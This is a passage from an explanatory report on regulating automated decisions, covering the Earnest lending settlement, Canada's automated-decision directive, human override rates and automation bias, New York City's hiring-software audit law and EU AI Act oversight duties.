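Two months after the CFPB withdrew the circulars, Massachusetts showed that a state could enforce the duty without them. On 10 July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million in a settlement (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations. The payment also covered claims about discrimination and about automatic refusals of applicants without a green card, so it is impossible to tell how much of it was for the claim about inaccurate letters.

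The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how the letters allegedly came to give the wrong reasons. Employees who turned down an application picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models weighed facts about an applicant's education, such as the rank of her school, her type of degree and the loan default rate among people from her school. Various versions of the menu left out some of these factors, and if the true reason was missing, the employee chose another.

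Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically, but the model sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out the reason for the refusal "without insight as to why the model declined the application". The 2022 circular had declared this situation unlawful.

Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions and can validate each reason in every letter. It must document its lending decisions and keep the records for four years, report to the attorney general annually for three years after an initial compliance report, and hand over raw data on request. These terms are much more demanding than Regulation B, which lets lenders decide how to make sure their reasons are accurate. But they bind only one company, and the settlement does not give how many letters were wrong.

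### Who can check the letters, and who gains from them

An inspector can check most of this duty without understanding AI. They can check the deadline by comparing dates, and anyone can see whether a letter gives only a failed score as its reason. Comparing the facts that counted in Earnest's models with the options in its menu was enough to find the alleged fault there. Regulation B made this possible by defining an accurate reason as one that the lender actually considered or scored, which inspectors can check in the lender's records. The GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" gave Europe's authorities nothing so concrete to compare. The duty becomes hard to check only where a complicated model produced the score, because an inspector must then decide which explanation method to trust.

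An applicant who is given "length of credit history" as the reason for a refusal cannot tell whether it was the real one, so she has no grounds for a complaint. The accuracy of stated reasons therefore depends on agencies that can demand internal records, and the main federal one has cut back. Bank supervisors are still interested, however. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS.

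Applicants with a mistake on file probably gain the most from a letter explaining why they were refused. If the letter cites late payments that never happened, the applicant knows what to dispute and, where a consumer report was involved, which company to contact. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law will make this easier from January 2027 by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. People with high card balances also get a rough idea of what to change. For someone with a short credit history, the letter does little more than explain the refusal.

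Congress also hoped that requiring lenders to explain their decisions would make them less likely to discriminate. But the attorney general alleged that Earnest's use of school default rates, which ended in 2017, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Some versions of the menu did not include this factor, so the letters could conceal the reason that might have prompted a discrimination complaint.

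## Officials who review algorithmic recommendations

American lenders must give reasons for a refusal, but they can choose whether an employee takes part in the decision. Canada's federal government has made that choice for its departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, lets software decide minor matters alone but requires a human to make the final decision where the effects on people are likely to be high or very high. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, requires departments to follow the directive, although it is not a statute.

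The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a permit or admitting a visitor to Canada. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even if the software only provides a score or a summary to an officer who makes the decision. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not exempt a department from the directive, although companies could hope to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way.

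### How a questionnaire determines who decides

A department assesses how serious a system's effects could be by completing a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must publish the result. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, including whether the decision can be reversed and whether the system uses personal data. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions.

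A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. It then expresses the score as a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25 per cent puts the system in Level I, up to 50 per cent in Level II, up to 75 per cent in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

Suppose a department wants software to recommend which benefit applications to refuse. The software scores 90 points for risk, or 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III, where a human must make each final decision. It also scores 61 points for precautions, or 79 per cent. One more point, which could come from one of the four questions about whom the department consulted, would take it past the 80 per cent mark and qualify it for a deduction. Its risk score would fall to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the software could then refuse applications by itself. The deduction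 rewards departments for taking precautions, but for a system just above the Level III boundary, it can remove one of those precautions, the human decision-maker.

The guidance also directs officials to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On risk questions, this can place a department that knows little about a vendor's software at a lower level than one that has examined the same software closely.

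The level determines many of the department's duties. These are the main ones in the 2023 version of the directive:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Expert review of the system | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General account published | Reasons given with each refusal | Reasons given with each refusal | Reasons given with each refusal |
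| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

An inspector could use documents to check every row of this table except human intervention, which matters most to the person affected. The directive requires "specific human intervention points" at Levels III and IV, but the 2023 text does not state what the human must examine or how anyone could verify that they had examined it. An officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds therefore still counts as having made the final decision each time.

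The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to fill part of this gap. Reviewers at the top two levels would check the system's recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". Departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where a human overrode the system, and would use these records to correct problems. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which administers the directive, would monitor how departments carried it out.

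The government has since revised the directive, and *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for Canadian AI compliance, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems. The May 2026 guidance numbers several duties differently from the proposal, so the final wording seems to differ in places. The guidance does not mention a record of overrides, so it is unclear whether the revised directive kept that part of the proposal. Such a record would be useful, although a count of overrides can easily mislead.

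Enforcement is internal to the Canadian government. The Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure it considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allows.

### Eighteen assessments and 409 systems

By 2024, five years after the directive took effect, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. That year, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department.

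The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced the government's first public register of its AI systems in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems at 42 institutions in the register. Departments were already using 39 per cent of them (about 160) and were still developing another 44 per cent.

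Dividing 18 by 160 doesn't show how often departments followed the directive, because the two numbers come from different years and measure different things. The register lists AI of every kind, including chatbots and legal search tools that make no decisions about people. The directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions, though some of those are simple rule-based programs that may not count as AI.

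The directive also has large exemptions. It binds about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, whose statute excludes it. It does not apply to national security systems, although under the guide, departments should still comply as far as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly changes them, and research systems are exempt unless they affect real clients. A department can also ask a government review board to excuse it from a requirement. But amendments in 2023 extended the directive to the government's internal services, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and under the guide, software that screens job applicants is covered.

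Das and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the registered systems were for internal use, but internal systems can still affect the public. One system at the employment department highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. An officer still decides, but she may read the highlighted parts first and skim or skip the rest. The register rarely describes how departments train staff to recognise a system's mistakes or how much freedom staff have to disagree with it.

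An outsider cannot tell which of the 409 systems needed an assessment and did not get one. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are". She suggests that the register link to each assessment and perhaps show whether a human oversees the system, and at what point. Those two additions would make compliance with the directive much easier to check. The government promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026, and its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded "substantial progress" in June.

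### How often reviewers disagree

The Canadian register has no column for override rates, the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers change. Researchers and journalists have obtained these rates for a few European systems.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they had done so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote the report, later attributed this to a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was more objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, determined which data it used,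 not because clerks rarely changed the profiles. The government abolished the system the following year.

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and they consider its ratings when deciding on leave and parole. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool 3.2 per cent of the time. The auditing organisation Eticas published a critical study of RisCanvi in 2024, when the prison service was still using it.

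Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she has reported him. Eticas found in an external audit in 2022 that officers kept the software's rating in about 95 per cent of cases. They could raise the rating but not lower it, so the other 5 per cent includes only cases in which they thought the software had rated the risk too low. In January 2025 the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, which no longer has the lowest rating, "no appreciable risk".

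Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which immigration cases officials should pursue. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool, and the *Guardian* reported in November 2024 that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. The Home Office replied that a person reviews every recommendation. Even if so, an official with a long queue saves time by agreeing. Requiring a short reason in both cases would remove this incentive but make reviews somewhat slower. In 2025 Privacy International complained about the tool to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator.

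These rates are low, and Niklas's explanation for the Polish figure suggests that many clerks there were not really reviewing the recommendations. But the rates don't show how often the software was wrong.

### Why an override rate alone proves little

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers change ten of the 1,000. Four of these changes correct errors, and the other six replace right recommendations with wrong ones. The reviewers have overridden 1 per cent of the recommendations and caught 8 per cent of the software's errors, but they have raised the total number of errors from 50 to 52.

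Two other teams with exactly the same override rate could have had very different results:

| | Wrong recommendations changed | Right recommendations changed | Override rate | Share of errors caught | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team above | 4 | 6 | 1% | 8% | 52 |
| A careful team | 10 | 0 | 1% | 20% | 40 |
| A harmful team | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0% | 60 |

A regulator who sees only the 1 per cent override rate cannot tell these teams apart. Demanding more overrides would not fix the problem, because reviewers could meet a 5 per cent minimum by changing 50 recommendations at random. On average they would correct two or three errors and introduce 47 or 48, raising the total number of errors to about 95.

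Judging the reviewers requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Besides the planted errors and second reviews described earlier, later events sometimes reveal this. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a Spanish review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén found that 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. Even that figure does not establish how many of the 55 an attentive officer could have recognised as being in danger. Wrongly high ratings are harder still to find, because if RisCanvi wrongly rates a prisoner as dangerous and staff keep him in prison, he has no chance to prove the rating wrong.

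### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice despite having better information.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges and responding to events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do, and half had only the gauges. The aid was usually right, but it missed some events and gave wrong advice on others. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew this.

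In a laboratory study, students who relied on an automated aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. The unaided group's results show that the events were easy to notice. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although their gauges contradicted it. A caseworker with years of experience might do better than these students.

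Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They were no more likely to follow advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than the same advice labelled as coming from a human expert. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which an algorithm helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse parents of childcare benefit fraud, and this may have affected the result.

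The two results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether officials trust a machine more than a person, while Skitka and colleagues asked whether people using a machine notice its errors. An official might defer equally to software and to a senior colleague, and so miss the errors of both. The second question matters more for a law that relies on human review.

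### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that a human must have discretion or make the final decision. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

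Green argues that none of the three approaches has good evidence behind it. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to avoid. People given discretion do not necessarily use it well, and they both accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override software that estimates a defendant's risk, so their override rate would look healthy, but they typically do so to detain people whom it recommended for release. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

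Green also mentions contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened child abuse reports overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Reviewers can therefore correct such errors, but lawmakers cannot assume that they will.

Second, he argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. When critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased, the agency can answer that a person makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who is usually a junior employee with little say over the software.

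In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was imperfect. It still allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, reasoning that they had discretion over how to use them. That safeguard depends on how well judges can recognise a misleading score.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency would then publish this justification and could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved it. Canada's questionnaire resembles the first step, but officials score their own project, and the questionnaire does not require them to test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

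The survey covers what the 41 policies require, and Green infers their effects mainly from studies of other settings, so it cannot show how often human oversight has failed under these policies. The argument about legitimacy is also hard to test, because nobody can observe whether an agency would have dropped a bad system without a reviewer to point to. The argument seems plausible, but Poland's constitutional court ruled against the profiling system even though clerks reviewed its recommendations.

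### Designing for fallible reviewers

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable. They may lack the competence to spot errors or have reasons not to look for them. But democracies have long had to deal with officials whom nobody can fully trust, and they do it with elections, courts and separate branches of government. Laux argues that human oversight of AI can use similar methods, which he sets out as six principles. The examples here apply them to an immigration office:

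- **Justification.** Officials give reasons for their decisions, including when they agree with the software.
- **Periodical mandates.** Nobody reviews the same system indefinitely, and the office must regularly renew the reviewers' appointments.
- **Collective decisions.** More than one person reviews the most serious cases.
- **Limited competence of institutions.** The team that bought the software does not also judge whether oversight of it works.
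- **Justiciability and accountability.** An applicant can challenge the review before a court, and reviewers answer for how they did it.
- **Transparency.** The office publishes how it organises reviews and what they find.

Experiments support some of these principles better than others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer automation errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in another experiment that year, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs did no better than individuals. Two officers who see the same recommendation may make the same mistake, so a second reviewer probably helps more if she forms her own view before seeing it. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to this by requiring two people to confirm some biometric matches separately, but it does not guarantee that either forms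 a view before seeing the match.

Laux and Green both want institutions to compensate for weak individuals, and Green would not abolish human oversight. They differ mainly over where to put the effort. If reviewers can seldom catch an algorithm's errors however well an office organises them, the approval Green proposes before adoption matters most, because it may be the only chance to stop a bad system. Laux's principles could rescue oversight that now achieves little if good organisation makes a large difference. The experiments on accountability suggest that organisation matters somewhat, but they took place in simulators. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by planting known errors in its reviewers' caseload before and after changing how it organises their work.

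## New York City's audits of hiring software

Green wants government agencies to produce evidence about an algorithm before they use it. New York City has required some evidence from employers since 5 July 2023, but it concerns the software's results, not the people who review them. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, allows an employer to use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate such audits of commercial algorithms.

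Outsiders can rarely tell whether an employer has broken New York City's law on hiring software, mainly because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to their software. This is true even though the law sets a formula, a yearly deadline and a daily fine, which make it look much easier to check than a duty to give "meaningful information".

### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. This could include programs that rank CVs or score applicants on how they play online games. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, but the law imposes duties only on employers and employment agencies.

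The employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result, and must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the software and which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. This notice is due ten business days before use, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. In the notice, the employer must also tell candidates that they can ask for another selection process, but it need not offer one unless another law requires it, for instance for a disabled applicant.

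Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. The law does not specify whether each tool, each job posting or each applicant counts as a separate violation, which makes the potential total hard to calculate. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

### The impact ratio

The core of the audit is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software selects 200 of the men and 105 of the women. The selection rates are 50 per cent for the men and 35 per cent for the women, so the impact ratio is 1 for the men and 35/50, or 0.70, for the women.

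Auditors repeat this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but the law does not require it for age or disability. If the software scores applicants rather than selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. This share can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants, because an employer that interviews only the top tenth may interview very different shares of each group even if equal shares scored above the median.

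American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a standard known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio for women in the example is below 0.8, and the software would have had to select 120 women, 15 more than it did, to reach it. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant experience. A higher ratio does not rule out discrimination by the employer either.

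Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.10, and keep using the software unchanged. Publication was meant to let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers to buy fairer ones. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio of 0.70 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Employers with good results lose little by publishing them, but those with bad results may find it cheaper to pay the city's fine than to face a lawsuit.

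### How the rules narrowed the law

"Substantially assist" could cover almost any software that influences a hiring decision. DCWP defined it much more narrowly in April 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including one made by a person.

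An employer might rank applicants by combining a software score with an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 40 per cent and the others for 30 per cent each, but not if all three count equally, even though the software and the applicants are the same and the score may still decide who gets the job. Only the employer knows the weights, and it may not have written them down. It could also say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and outsiders could not easily contradict it.

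This is much the same loophole that the word "solely" created in Article 22 of the GDPR, except that here the city's own rules widened it. Groves and colleagues analysed the public comments and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). A narrower law has some merit, since auditing every program that sorts a spreadsheet would waste money. But DCWP could have exempted minor tools based on what they do, which an inspector can observe, rather than on how much weight a recruiter gives them.

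### 391 employers and 18 audits

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices to applicants as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed. Wright and colleagues then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

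The sample leaned towards professional jobs because most of the employers hired Cornell graduates. It also included some employers that an earlier search had identified as posting audits, so the count of 18 may overstate how common posting was. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

The study cannot show how many of the 373 employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer may legally post no audit if it uses no hiring software or gives the software too little weight for the law to apply. It may also never have heard of the law, or have commissioned an audit and not published it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who sees only that an audit is missing cannot treat this as a violation without knowing whether the duty applied. They could count the employers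 that had complied but could not calculate what share were required to.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its software.

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that included ratios under 0.8, though it may have stopped using the software. The interviews are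 anecdotal, but they are consistent with employers' incentive to publish only good results.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 organisations, including about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

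At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is hard to compare with nine in 386, because an audit contains many ratios and counts if even one is low, and the later collection was also much larger. It does show that some employers publish unflattering numbers.

The bigger difficulty is what the numbers measure. An auditor may pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring algorithms, described to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, how a model could favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it works like this:

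| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

An audit of the pooled data would report perfect equality, although each job on its own falls below the warning line.

Something similar happens with real software. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined four million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022, before the law applied. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, about one in ten of those with enough data had both a ratio below 0.8 and a gap against Black applicants too large to attribute to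 chance. Black applicants sent roughly a quarter of their applications to these positions. American discrimination guidelines apply to each job separately, so an employer with a reassuring pooled audit could still face legal trouble.

Missing data can matter just as much. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose another 100 people in the first example had not stated their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected every one, the women's rate would be 105/400 and their ratio 0.525. If it selected every one, the rate would be 205/400 and the ratio 1.025. The published ratio of 0.70 is compatible with either result. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Their assumption is deliberately extreme,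 but the share was still 28 per cent when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

An employer with too little data of its own may use "test data", and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. Some auditors used random computer-generated scores for made-up applicants, which don't show how the software treats real ones. Auditors divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

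Much of this was legal, because the law specifies the calculation precisely but leaves the auditor and the employer a lot of freedom over its inputs. Missing dates are easier to identify as violations. Employers must state when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86 per cent of the audits.

### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review concluded that the system was ineffective.

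Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Fixing the helpline might not produce many more complaints, because applicants who never received a notice seldom know that software rejected them.

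DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

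The 17 are potential violations, not companies, and nobody has established how many were real. All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so the city had inspected only employers that had at least tried to comply. The comparison shows that DCWP missed problems in documents it had, but it does not cover employers that posted no documents, where most violations would be.

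DCWP's shortcomings were partly due to limited resources. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the department's approach as "education-first". But the city's technology office had been available to help, and the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when deciding on possible violations or used its own enforcement workbook.

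Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller read it as allowing this. The Comptroller's reading seems right at least for public documents, since anyone may inspect a website and DCWP had already done so 32 times.

### What the city has changed since

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, annual checks that employers had renewed their audits, and help from the technology office. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software, which could show how much weight employers actually give a score.

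However, DCWP declined to examine why people complained so rarely, create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had flagged. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But because it waited for complaints on a line that lost them, it would have lacked such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. This could help a good deal, although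 the department must deal with subscription traps, hidden fees and personalised prices as well as hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees. None of these measures changes the definition that lets employers exempt themselves.

### Whether the audits were worth having

Defenders of the law can point to an audit practice that barely existed before it. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, turns the statute into a list of criteria that a tool must meet. Eticas, the organisation that examined VioGén and RisCanvi, built software to automate the required tests and described the gaps it found, including unreliable data (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI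 hiring systems*, 2025). Such experience is hard to get without a law that makes somebody pay for audits, and it should be useful elsewhere, for instance in Illinois, which is introducing audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models.

The audits are uneven in practice, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can therefore look for an auditor whose methods suit it. One auditor told clients whether their tools had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

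The disclosures have helped researchers more than applicants. Without the law, nobody outside these companies would have seen the low ratios in half of the audits, and the Comptroller would have had nothing to compare. But trained students struggled to find the documents in half an hour, and none of the reports they found gave an applicant enough information to decide whether to apply. It is also unclear what an applicant should do about a low ratio, since no law makes employers publish the same figure for human recruiters, who may be worse.

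Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because only employers that choose to publish their audits can be observed. The city could fix much of this by requiring every employer that uses software to screen applicants to file a short declaration, either attaching an audit or stating why the tool is exempt and how much weight its score carries. An employer known to use such software would then violate the law by not filing, and if it filed a false declaration, inspectors would have a specific claim to disprove. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcement agency keep a public repository of audits, which could also hold the declarations.

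It is harder to say whether the city should set a pass mark. A pass mark would stop employers from publishing a ratio of 0.10 and continuing to use the software. But as long as employers can pool jobs and use invented applicants, many could reach 0.8 without changing how they treat applicants. A pass mark would also give them another reason to claim an exemption. The city would do better to fix the law's coverage and the audit data first.

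Unlike New York City's law, Connecticut's new law on hiring software does not require audits, though it does require detailed notices to applicants and employees, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law takes effect in October 2027. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools and to produce good results in court, but no reason to publish bad ones.

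## High-risk AI rules delayed before they applied: the EU and Colorado

New York City's law covers one kind of software and checks only its results. The EU's AI Act and a Colorado law, both from 2024, covered AI in hiring, lending, education and several other fields, and required companies to deal with risks before anyone was harmed. No company has yet had to comply with either set of duties. The EU's postponement took effect six days before most of its high-risk duties were due to start, and Colorado replaced its law less than seven weeks before the start date.

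### Who does what under the AI Act

Suppose a vendor sells a retailer software that ranks CVs, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as an example of a high-risk use. The vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer, and four articles divide the legal duties between the two companies.

Under Article 13, the vendor must make the software transparent enough for the retailer to interpret its output and use it properly. The vendor must also supply instructions that cover the software's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. To meet Article 14's duty of effective oversight, the vendor can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the retailer to put in place, or do both. For example, the product could include a screen that asks recruiters for their own view before showing the ranking.

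Article 26 then requires the retailer to follow the instructions, monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months. The retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A breach can cost it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under Article 86, the retailer also owes a rejected applicant an explanation on request. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so an applicant rejected by software alone would probably rely on the GDPR instead.

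Article 14 lists five things that the vendor must enable the retailer's recruiters to do. An inspector could check some of them much more easily than others:

| What the recruiter must be able to do | What the vendor's documents can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the software's limits and notice malfunctions | The manual warns that the software handles career breaks badly | Whether recruiters notice when it does |
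| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning appears on the screen | Whether recruiters rely on the software any less after reading it |
| Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains what a score of 62 means | Whether recruiters draw the right conclusion from a 62 |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The screen has an override button | Whether recruiters use it in the right cases |
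| Stop the software safely | The manual describes a stop button | Very little, since the inspector can press it |

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how much time an overseer needs. The retailer could appoint a trained recruiter with full authority to override the software and then give her 400 CVs to review a day. The vendor could show that its design allows careful review, and the retailer could produce her training certificate. An authority might argue that she lacked the "necessary support", but it could not cite a minimum review time.

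### A duty to be aware of a bias

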